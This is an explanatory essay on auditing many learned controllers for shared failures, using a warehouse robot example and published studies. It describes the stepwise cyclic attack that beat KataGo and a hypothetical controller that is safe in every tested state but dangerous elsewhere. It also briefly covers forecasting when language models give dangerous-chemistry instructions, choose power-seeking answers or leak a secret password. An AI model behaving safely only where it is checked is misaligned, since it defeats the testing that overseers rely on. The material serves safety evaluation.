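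*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. Twelve language models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, the expected number of shared failures under independence is F₁F₂/T. For two programs that each fail five of 20 tests, that is 1.25.

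On ordinary tests, an average of 65.9% of pairs had significantly more shared failures than they would if failures were independent. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the figure was 71.8%. With independent failures, about 5% of pairs should have shown a significant excess. The calculation assumes that all tests are equally hard, so some of the excess comes from differences in difficulty. That part is just as relevant to an auditor, because differences in difficulty also cause the joint failures in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

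Programs that fail on different inputs can still share a fault. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 patterns of failure. Nogueira and colleagues inspected the code and traced most of these patterns to a single mistake. The programs relied on general properties of a grid, such as its size, instead of how its values were arranged. An auditor who groups failures by pattern could therefore report one fault as many.

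### The attack on KataGo

Programs trained by separate groups can share a fault, even if they play far better than any human. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The program KataGo learned Go through self-play, which means playing against itself and learning from the games. When it plays, it also searches ahead through possible moves, and the amount of search is measured in search steps per move, called visits.

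In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network for its likely moves but had no access to the network's parameters.

The first adversary beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass at a point where ending the game meant losing. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that prevented KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the protected version. They trained another adversary against the protected version, and it discovered what they call the cyclic attack:

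1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks lost.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones form a closed ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. The adversary captures the whole ring and wins the game.

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. In one game that the researchers analysed in detail, even a player with only a few months' experience might have found a move that saved the ring.

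The adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected version of KataGo when KataGo did not search. It still won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Against the unprotected version, the adversary won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, a search that takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Yet the adversary is a weak player, and a Go novice on the research team beat it.

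Without further training, the same adversary won eight of 132 games against Leela Zero and five of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, not those of its actual opponents.

Human players were more successful because they could adapt. A Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. He won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won when he gave the bot nine extra stones at the start. He also beat Leela Zero, and other people used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. An auditor who compared these programs in ring positions might therefore have found them agreeing on a wrong assessment.

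### How the defences fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. After further training, however, the adversary used a slightly different form of the attack and won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

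*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other used a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. The table shows how often new or retrained adversaries won with the cyclic attack. The first row comes from Wang and colleagues.

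| Defence | Visits per move by the defending program | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| More of the same training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Newer attacks added to the training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
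| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 network also had an unrelated weakness. Another adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for no reason.

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the defended program lost only a small percentage of games to the attacks it had trained against. The separately trained adversary won 4% of games at 4,096 visits, but it needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program.

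These results cover networks up to May 2024. Replaying only the known failures would have made the repair look much better than it was, as with the retrained controllers for the one-legged Hopper robot.

### Why self-play did not correct the fault

Self-play gives the program few examples from which to learn that a ring-shaped group may be unsafe. Such groups are normally very rare, and to punish the mistake, one copy of the program would first have to surround the ring, which can take over 100 moves. Both copies use a network that wrongly rates the ring as safe, so one is unlikely to attack it and the other is unlikely to defend it. Wang and colleagues argue that self-play should remove weaknesses that are easy to discover, because a program that exploits its own mistakes will learn to avoid them.

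This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has proved it. The vision transformer results suggest that convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining candidate, because playing only against an identical opponent may discourage exploration.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. During the nine rounds of attack and defence, KataGo played 18% of its training games against an adversary, but it still lost to new forms of the cyclic attack. What it learned about one kind of ring didn't carry over reliably to others. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better, but Tseng and colleagues did not test this.

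The win rates in Go can't be used to estimate collision rates in a warehouse, because people there don't plan ways to make a robot hit them. The same mechanism could still operate there. If the simulator almost never creates a certain situation, none of the 2,000 controllers will get much practice in it, and an unusual delivery or a new floor plan could make that situation common in the real warehouse.

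### When diversity helps

Programs can be useful for checking each other even if they fail together more often than they would by chance. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 27 of the 48 programs matched the reference program on all million inputs, so comparing the outputs of all 48 would have exposed every failure of the other 21. An audit can detect a fault if even one controller behaves differently, so it doesn't need the correct majority that voting requires.

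Voting also reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and the other 47 averaged only about 173. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting that one program.

Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement they would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. The choice of models mattered more, and groups of five drawn from the two models whose failures overlapped least achieved 69% of the improvement possible with independent failures.

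An auditor can measure this overlap with a ratio that Ghanem proposes for pairs of systems. Adapted to controllers, it is

ρ = (share of states in which both fail) / (share in which A fails × share in which B fails).

A ρ of 1 means the failures are independent, and a higher ρ means they coincide more often than they would by chance. Suppose the warehouse auditor tests three controllers, each from a different recipe, on the same 2,000 hazardous starts. A fails in 100, B in 80 and C in 100. A and B fail together in 60 starts, but only four would be expected if their failures were independent, so ρ is 15. A and C fail together in five, the number expected if their failures were independent, so ρ is 1. Comparing A with B would miss 60 of A's 100 failures, while comparing A with C would miss only five. C is therefore the better controller to compare with A, even though it fails more often than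 B.

To calculate ρ, the auditor needs an oracle that can recognise a failure when both controllers make the same mistake. The ratio also applies only to the starts in the test, so a low value can't rule out a shared fault at other starts.

### Comparing across data, objectives and methods

The ten warehouse recipes differ in algorithm, reward and settings, but they may share important assumptions. The auditor should list what they have in common and look for controllers that differ in those respects. The table gives invented examples.

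| What all the recipes share | Possible shared fault | Controller to compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people never run | Leaving too little room for someone running | One trained on recorded movements from real warehouses |
| The reward has no penalty for near misses | Passing too close to people | One trained with a penalty for coming close |
| All controllers learn by trial and error | Poor choices in situations that training rarely produces | A planning program that calculates a route from a map |

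The tests have to include the situation as well. If nobody runs in the test simulator either, a controller trained on real movements may behave exactly like the others.

### Adding an independent baseline

A hand-written controller can serve as a baseline if it follows a simple safety principle. Suppose the robot travels at 2 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and slows down by 2 m/s every second. It needs 1.2 metres and 1.1 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers another 1.65 metres in that time. At 2 m/s, the baseline therefore brakes whenever someone is less than 2.85 metres ahead.

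In the earlier comparison, all 2,000 controllers chose the same action in 360 of the 1,000 reference states near a person or an edge. The auditor queries the baseline in those 360 states. Suppose it brakes in 45 where all the trained controllers continue. The auditor then tests the controllers' shared choice in each of the 45 states with 20 sets of random numbers. In 41 states, the robot passes safely, so the baseline did not need to brake. In the other four, a person steps back from a shelf into the robot's path, and the robot hits them in 52 of 80 runs. Comparing the trained controllers with each other could not have exposed this fault.

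The baseline can be right where the trained controllers are wrong, even if it stops so often that nobody would install it. Similarly, a Go novice would lose almost every game against KataGo but could spot the danger to the ring.

An auditor can also derive a baseline formally, using software to calculate which actions keep the robot able to avoid a collision in a simplified model of the floor. Ghanem argues that, for the kinds of fault they cover, formal proofs and fixed-rule analysis tools don't share the blind spots of learned systems. This argument is theoretical and about software security, so the auditor should still measure how often the baseline and the trained controllers fail together.

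### Testing against an absolute rule

A baseline can make mistakes too, so the auditor should also check every controller against a fixed safety rule. For the warehouse, the rule could be that the robot must always be able to stop before reaching a person. A program can check this at every step of the recorded episodes without running the controllers again. If all 2,000 controllers break the rule in the same state, the auditor sees 2,000 violations instead of perfect agreement. The rule also catches near misses, which a check for contact alone would miss.

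A rule covers only the dangers its authors thought of. The rule against early passing worked perfectly against the attack it was meant to stop but did nothing to prevent the cyclic attack. Errors in the rule or the oracle can also make every controller look safe. If the contact check doesn't register collisions with a person's outstretched arm, no controller will fail for causing one. Someone who knows the warehouse should therefore review the rule and watch a sample of the episodes that passed.

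## What can be claimed about states no controller has tried

After an audit has used up its episodes, there are still states that no controller has entered. Some are rare under the conditions the simulator reproduces. For example, the simulator could put two people and a fallen box in the same aisle, but didn't in 100,000 episodes. Others arise only when conditions change, such as when the company moves the shelves or adds a second kind of robot, and the simulator never produces these however long it runs. Statistics can put an upper limit on the risk from rare states, but any claim about changed conditions needs assumptions that the trials can't confirm.

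### Rare situations under the expected conditions

A rare mode is a kind of situation that arises in a small share ε of episodes. All m test episodes miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, and at least one of N episodes in use contains it with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. The chance that the audit misses the mode and the company later meets it is therefore

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

Suppose the company installs 500 robots and each makes about 550 trips a day, which comes to 100 million episodes a year. The table shows the chance for an audit of 100,000 episodes.

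| How often the mode arises | Expected occurrences in a year | Chance that the audit misses it and the company meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 episodes | 10,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 | 10% |

More testing mostly means that the modes it misses are rarer. Increasing the number of test episodes from 100,000 to a million lowers the chance of missing a one-in-a-million mode from 90% to 37%, but the chance of missing a mode that arises once in 22 million episodes is still about 95%.

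The auditor can at least put an upper bound on the total number of collisions, because the zero-failure bound applies to all episodes from the same distribution, including those with rare modes. If the company installs the same mix of controllers, the bound of 0.003% from 100,000 clean episodes allows up to about 3,000 collisions a year. With that mix, the earlier estimate that 0.08% of further episodes will enter a cell the audit never reached implies about 80,000 such episodes a year.

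### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

The zero-failure bound uses only whether each test failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also uses how close each test came to failing. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a language model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A model might refuse a query in every test even though the query's elicitation probability is 0.1%.

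The highest elicitation probability tends to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so a test of 1,000 queries can forecast the highest probability among 100,000. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10^−3, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−2. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in queries, one query in 10,000 has a probability of at least 10^−1.33, or 4.6%, and one in 100,000 has at least 10^−0.89, or 13%.

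The method gives a query with elicitation probability p the score ψ = −log(−log p). It assumes that, for high scores,

log(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b,

fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, and extends the line. The justification comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century.

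Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. They also asked a model multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and similar behaviour, under different instructions. The forecast of its highest probability of choosing the bad answer was off by 0.05 on average.

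The total risk can be high even when every query has a low probability of eliciting a bad answer. If that probability is 0.01% for each of 100,000 queries, at least one bad answer is almost certain.

A warehouse auditor could use the robot's shortest distance to a person as the score. Suppose the robot comes within 60 cm of someone in one episode out of 100 and within 50 cm in one out of 1,000. If the distance keeps falling by 10 cm each time episodes become ten times rarer, it reaches zero in about one episode out of 100 million. A company that runs about 100 million episodes a year should then expect about one collision a year. This forecast covers 1,000 times as many episodes as the test, which is about as far as published experiments have extrapolated.

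### When the forecast is too low

The method assumes that the test and the later use draw from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Even when the distributions match, the test may contain no example of a rare mode, in which case the line describes only ordinary situations. A robot that keeps its distance from people it can see may drive into someone crouching behind a trolley, and its distances in ordinary episodes contain no information about that.

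Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, deliberately created this problem in a grid task where a controller must reach a goal without stepping on traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, and the rest had none. The test used 96 layouts, and the simulated deployment used 1,920. The formula for rare modes gives an 82% chance that a layout with traps appears in the deployment but not in the test.

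The forecast can also fail on real data. Schwarzer and Niekum took from a public collection of conversations the prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models.

Forecasts become less accurate when the test differs from deployment. In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. When the test contained only the mildest kind of attempt and the deployment contained the other kinds, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme values, if the deployment is large enough.

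Their remedy is to retrain the model to make the forecast accurate. In the grid task, this reduced the squared error by a factor of 14 and improved the worst result. But the training needs examples of the rare mode, so it can't prepare a controller for a situation nobody thought to include. An auditor also usually has no authority to retrain the controllers.

### Why trials cannot separate two controllers that differ only elsewhere

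When conditions change, a situation can be common in use although it never arises in testing. The chance that the test misses it is then 100% for any number of episodes. A simple argument shows that no method of comparison can make up for this:

1. Let T be the set of all states in which any controller acted or answered a query during the audit.
2. Take a controller A that is safe everywhere, and define a controller B that copies A in T but drives towards the nearest person in every other state.
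3. From a start in T, both choose the same action and, given the same random numbers, reach the same next state. That state is also in T, because A entered it during the audit. The same holds at every later step, so the two episodes are identical.
4. The records of A and B therefore match in every respect, including actions, routes, failures and coverage.
5. Any rule that turns these records into a verdict gives both controllers the same verdict. If it passes A, it also passes B.

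Testing more states makes T larger, but unless T contains every state, we can always define another B. The argument applies to every audit method that relies only on trials, because distances, disagreements and coverage figures are all calculated from the same records.

It is reasonable to assume that nobody would train a controller like B, but that is an assumption about what training produces, and trials inside T can't confirm it. Training can also produce milder versions of B by accident. KataGo, for example, played ordinary games at a superhuman level and still misjudged ring positions.

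*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) includes a task small enough to check completely. In this task, Poisoned Apple, a controller moves around a grid of 25 cells, collecting good apples and avoiding poisoned ones. The researchers trained controllers on one arrangement of apples, retrained them on another, and then tested them on the first. With ordinary retraining, no controller picked up a poisoned apple in any episode, so an auditor who saw only the episodes would have found no failures. But when the researchers checked every state where a poisoned apple was within reach, the controllers chose the unsafe action in 7% of them on average.

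The auditor can make claims about untried states only by adding an assumption that rules out controllers like B. The main options are a model of the environment, a limit on how abruptly behaviour can change, and a proof that covers a whole set of policies.

### Assuming a known model of the environment

If the auditor knows how the environment responds to every action, a few queries can be enough to settle what happens in all states. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, call their version importance-driven testing. It needs a model that gives the probability of each next state, and a deterministic controller. It works as follows:

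1. For each state, calculate the highest and lowest probability of staying safe among all policies that agree with the controller's answers so far. These are the optimistic and pessimistic estimates.
2. If the pessimistic estimate meets the required level, mark the state as safe, because even the worst choices elsewhere would not cause too much danger. If the optimistic estimate falls short, mark the state as unsafe.
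3. Rank the remaining states by how much the choice of action can change the optimistic estimate.
4. Ask the controller what it would do in the highest-ranked states, delete the actions it rejects from the model, and repeat.

The open edge beside the south-east corner of the warehouse floor shows why this saves queries. Before any query, the optimistic estimate of safety is 100% in every cell, because some policy always avoids the edge, and the pessimistic estimate is 0%, because some policy always drives to the corner and falls. The corner is queried first because it is the only cell where one action rules out staying safe. Controller C goes north there, which leaves no route to a fall in the model, so the pessimistic estimate rises to 100% in every cell. This one query proves C safe across the whole floor, including cells that no episode entered.

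Controller D outputs "east". The corner becomes unsafe, and the two neighbouring cells rank highest in the next round, since a step from either can lead into the corner. The unsafe area grows this way until it includes every cell from which D falls.

In one experiment, a controller had to cross a grid with lava and slippery tiles. There were 196 states, counting the direction the controller faced. The method classified all of them after 33 queries, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. Choosing the queries at random meant querying almost every state. This controller had always started from the same place in training. Another controller, trained from random starts, was safe in every state where safety was possible.

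Pranger and colleagues also checked controllers for a drone flying between buildings in the wind, a task with 25,517 states. The controllers' designers had meant them to be safe, but in the two strongest winds the method found 15 and 775 states where the controller was unsafe even though a safe choice existed. At a lower wind level, the check took about four and a half minutes, compared with 30 minutes for a check that chose states at random.

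The main drawback is that the proof requires a model of the environment and holds only for what that model describes. If the model has no running people, the proof doesn't cover them. The calculation also has to include every state. The largest experiment, on a skiing game, had about 2.2 million states and took roughly two hours. A warehouse with three people has 120 million cells, which only approximate a continuous floor.

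The first ranking depends only on the model, so it is the same for all 2,000 controllers. The auditor can calculate it once and query every controller in the same states.

### Assuming that similar states lead to similar results

Without a model, the auditor might assume that behaviour changes gradually. Suppose a robot passes a person at a distance of 40 cm, and moving its starting point by 1 cm changes that distance by at most 4 cm. Every start within 10 cm of the tested one is then also free of collisions, so one test covers a small region.

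With many variables, these regions cover almost none of the state space. If each test covers a tenth of the range of every variable, covering all combinations of d variables takes 10^d tests. The last column of the table shows how much of each range a single test would have to cover for 100,000 tests to be enough.

| Variables | Example | Tests needed | Range each of 100,000 tests would have to cover |
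|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Position of the robot | 100 | 0.3% |
| 5 | Also its speed and one person's position | 100,000 | 10% |
| 9 | Inputs of the small wheeled robot | 1 billion | 28% |
| 24 | State of the simulated walking robot | 10^24 | 62% |

For the walking robot, one test would have to support claims about states that differ from the tested one by more than half the possible range in every reading at once. No useful controller behaves that uniformly. Many real states occupy only part of the full range, which makes the problem easier, but the auditor would have to show that the states produced by changed conditions lie in that same part.

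The limit on how fast results change is also hard to justify. The trials can't establish it, because controller B's behaviour changes abruptly just outside them. Even a well-behaved controller has to switch at some position from passing a person on the left to passing on the right, and near that position a tiny change leads to a different route.

Pranger and colleagues used an assumption of this kind to speed up their test on the skiing game. They grouped similar important states, tested a fifth of each group, and gave the whole group the same verdict. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but they warn that it can miss unsafe behaviour. If one state in a group of 25 is unsafe and the auditor tests five, the auditor has an 80% chance of missing it. If the auditor finds it, the other 24 states are also labelled unsafe.

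### Proving that a whole set of policies is safe

A proof can cover infinitely many controllers without testing them one at a time. For example, suppose a controller has a single parameter w, and at the open edge it turns north if 2w − 1 is positive and otherwise continues east. For any w between 0.6 and 1.4, 2w − 1 lies between 0.2 and 1.8, so every controller in that range turns north.

SAFEADAPT, the method that Anisimov and colleagues developed, does this for small neural networks. Its purpose is to let engineers retrain a safe controller for a new task without losing its safety on the old one:

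1. A program lists every state in which some action could lead directly to an unsafe state, and marks the safe actions there.
2. It looks for the largest range around each of the network's parameters within which the network always prefers a safe action in all the listed states. A technique called interval bound propagation carries these ranges through the network layer by layer, and produces limits that are certain to contain the output.
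3. During retraining, the program moves any parameter that leaves its range back to the nearest permitted value.

The proof requires that if a state has k safe actions, their combined probability exceeds k/(k + 1). With three safe actions, for example, the total must be more than 75%. At least one safe action then has a probability above 25%, and every unsafe action has a probability below 25%, so a controller that always takes its most probable action will take a safe one.

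On Poisoned Apple and on a grid with holes in the ice, controllers retrained in this way chose a safe action in every listed state. Controllers retrained in the ordinary way did so in 93% of the listed states on Poisoned Apple and 88% on the ice. The restricted controllers did as well as the others on the new task, except on the largest ice grid (64 cells), where they did slightly worse.

The method only works if a program can list all the dangerous states, which rules out cameras and most continuous sensors. The limits from interval bound propagation also get looser in deeper networks, so the provable range shrinks. The range surrounds one particular network, and separately trained controllers can have completely different parameters, so the warehouse auditor could not expect one range to contain all 2,000. The method is better suited to approving future updates of a controller that has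 already passed.

Another way to get a safe set is to restrict what a policy can choose. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) let a quadcopter's policy choose only among stable settings of a conventional flight controller. They conclude that every policy built from these settings keeps the quadcopter within safe limits, and all the policies they simulated did.

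The proof has a gap, however. For each setting, it uses a separate measure of how far the quadcopter is from its target, and shows that this measure falls while that setting is active, if the quadcopter is far enough away. But another setting's measure may rise during that time, so repeated switching could carry the quadcopter further and further out. This is a known problem in control theory, even when each setting is stable by itself. To rule it out, the proof would need one measure that falls under every setting. An auditor who receives a "safe by construction" controller therefore has to check the proof, just as they would check a test report.

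### A bound that becomes empty

A formal guarantee can be correct but uninformative. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) starts with a base policy whose violation rate has been bounded from data, and derives a bound for a new policy from how much the two differ. This is attractive for an audit by comparison because it uses a difference in behaviour to bound risk.

If the new policy is never more than α times as likely as the base policy to choose any action, then it is at most α^T times as likely to follow any route of T steps. Its violation rate is therefore at most α^T times that of the base policy.

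Suppose the base policy violates the safety rule in 0.1% of episodes and α is 1.1. The bound on the new policy's violation rate is then 0.26% after 10 steps and 12% after 50. From 73 steps onwards it exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out, although the new policy may be perfectly safe. Making the base policy 1,000 times safer only delays this point to 145 steps. Anisimov and colleagues note that SPoRt's bound becomes uninformative over long episodes for this reason.

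The problem is even more immediate for deterministic controllers, because the ratio is infinite if the new controller ever chooses an action that the base controller never takes. An auditor should therefore ask for the numerical value of a guarantee, computed for the real episode length and the controllers actually in use.

### Controllers that meet each other in use

An audit that covered every state of a robot alone on the floor would still miss the states in which it meets other robots. These joint states depend on what several controllers do at once. One robot can be in 20 places on the floor, so ten robots have about 10 trillion combinations of positions.

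A difference between controllers that is harmless when each is tested alone can become dangerous when two robots meet. At the wide corner, 1,300 controllers passed a standing person on the right and 700 passed on the left, all without a collision. If they treat an oncoming robot the same way, two robots that both keep right will pass safely, but one that keeps right and one that keeps left will steer towards the same side. About 46% of pairs would be mixed in this way if the company installed controllers at random. Testing controllers one at a time could not reveal this problem, because it depends on how two controllers are paired.

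Software agents can also interact when their operators expect them to work separately, for example if they can read and change the same files.

The simplest precaution is to install fewer kinds of controller. With one controller on every robot, the auditor has to test only how it behaves towards copies of itself. Five different controllers make 15 pairings, including each controller with a copy of itself, which is still manageable. But if all the robots run the same controller, they share its faults, and a single unusual event could stop or mislead the whole fleet.

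### Narrowing the operating conditions

Trials support claims only about the conditions they cover, so the company can try to keep the real warehouse within those conditions. It could allow at most two people in an aisle, keep the shelves where they were in the simulator, and require a new audit before any change.

It can also reduce the speed. At 2 m/s, the robot described earlier has to brake when someone walking towards it is 2.85 metres away. At 1 m/s, it needs only 0.35 metres and 0.6 seconds to stop, so 1.25 metres is enough. A person who steps out of an aisle two metres ahead is therefore too close only at the higher speed. Lower speed also helps in situations that nobody tested, provided stopping is safe there.

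These limits work only if someone enforces them. If a third person enters an aisle in one episode out of 10,000, the fleet spends 10,000 episodes a year outside the audited conditions. A list of permitted conditions also covers only the factors somebody thought of. It may specify the number of people and the floor plan but not the reflective jackets that staff start wearing the following winter.

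### Detecting unfamiliar states

A robot can also check during each trip whether its current state resembles those in the audit. The simplest detector stores the cells that the trials entered and raises an alarm in any other cell. If 0.08% of trips enter a new cell, a robot that makes 550 trips a day raises an alarm about once every two days, which a warehouse could tolerate.

The result depends on the size of the cells, as the estimate of new cells does. With the finer cells that include a second person, the robot would stop on most trips, and with very coarse cells it would almost never stop, even in danger. An auditor using a detector that measures a state's familiarity on a continuous scale faces the same choice when setting the alarm threshold.

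A detector also relies entirely on sensor readings. If a person crouches behind a trolley, the readings may be the same as for a trolley standing alone, which is familiar, so the detector may not raise an alarm. An alarm must come early enough to prevent an accident. If a robot moving at full speed detects an unfamiliar situation only half a metre from a person, it cannot stop in time.

The auditor can test a detector only on unusual states that somebody has produced, so the argument about controllers A and B applies to detectors too. A detector may recognise every unusual state in the test and still miss one that a new floor plan creates.

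Records from use can update the audit's estimates. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far during a model's deployment, and using it to forecast how much longer the model can stay in use at low risk. A warehouse company could do the same with the shortest distances between its machines and people, which would at least show a gradual change in conditions. A sudden change could still cause an accident before it appears in the forecast.

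### Falling back to a verified controller

A fallback lets the trained controller act only while a second controller could still keep the robot safe. The auditor then has to verify the fallback instead of every trained controller.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes such a system. Before each action, a program calculates the probability of an unsafe event if the robot takes that action and the backup controller takes over immediately after. If the probability is below the limit for that step, the robot takes the action; otherwise, the backup acts instead. If the backup is safe enough from every starting state, and the limits for all steps add up to at most 1%, the probability of an unsafe event in the whole episode is also at most 1%. With ten steps, for example, each could have a limit of 0.1%.

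This proof holds for any trained controller. It would cover all 2,000 in the warehouse, and even controller B, because the program would block B's dangerous actions. Unlike the trials, the proof doesn't depend on which states the controllers have entered.

But the program has to know how the environment responds. If it has to learn this from data, the guarantee requires a minimum number of visits to every combination of state and action. Leaving out a constant, that number is

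(H/ε′)² × S × log(A × S/δ),

where H is the number of steps within which a dangerous action leads to harm, ε′ is the permitted error, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With ten steps, an error of 0.1%, 400 states, four actions and a 5% chance of being wrong, each combination needs about 400 billion visits. The audit's 100,000 episodes contain about a million states altogether. So a guarantee learned from data would require visits to exactly the states that nobody has tried, and in practice the company would have to supply a model.

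The method did much better in experiments than this worst case suggests. It reached the required safety level on almost all of the small simulated tasks, and the exceptions mostly had more states. Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version that learns from images, but its guarantee holds only if the learned model is accurate enough.

A filter that adjusts actions is a less drastic alternative to handing over control. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, use a quantity h that is positive as long as the robot is safe, such as its distance from an edge. At each step, the filter chooses the action closest to the controller's own that satisfies

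predicted next h ≥ (1 − η) × current h + ρ.

Here η determines how quickly the robot may approach the danger, and ρ is a safety margin for errors in the prediction. With η = 0.3 and ρ = 0.1 metres, a robot 2 metres from the edge must have a predicted distance of at least 1.5 metres after the next step.

In the pole-balancing task CartPole, the filtered controllers never broke a safety limit. On simulated running and walking robots, the filter reduced violations in some settings but was much less reliable. The prediction errors were large, and often no available action satisfied the rule. When none does, the filter relaxes the rule, and Kushwaha and Biron state that it then no longer certifies safety. It can therefore lose its guarantee when the robot is closest to an accident. They also estimate ρ from recorded episodes, so the margin may be too small in a state unlike any in the records.

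The fallback also has to be safe in the state where it takes over. Braking is often a good choice, but when people approached from both ends of the narrow aisle, controllers that stopped were in collisions in 34 of 100 runs. A fallback that always brakes would do no better there. To prevent those collisions, the program would have to intervene earlier and keep the robot out of the aisle, which it can do only if its model includes people walking in from both ends.
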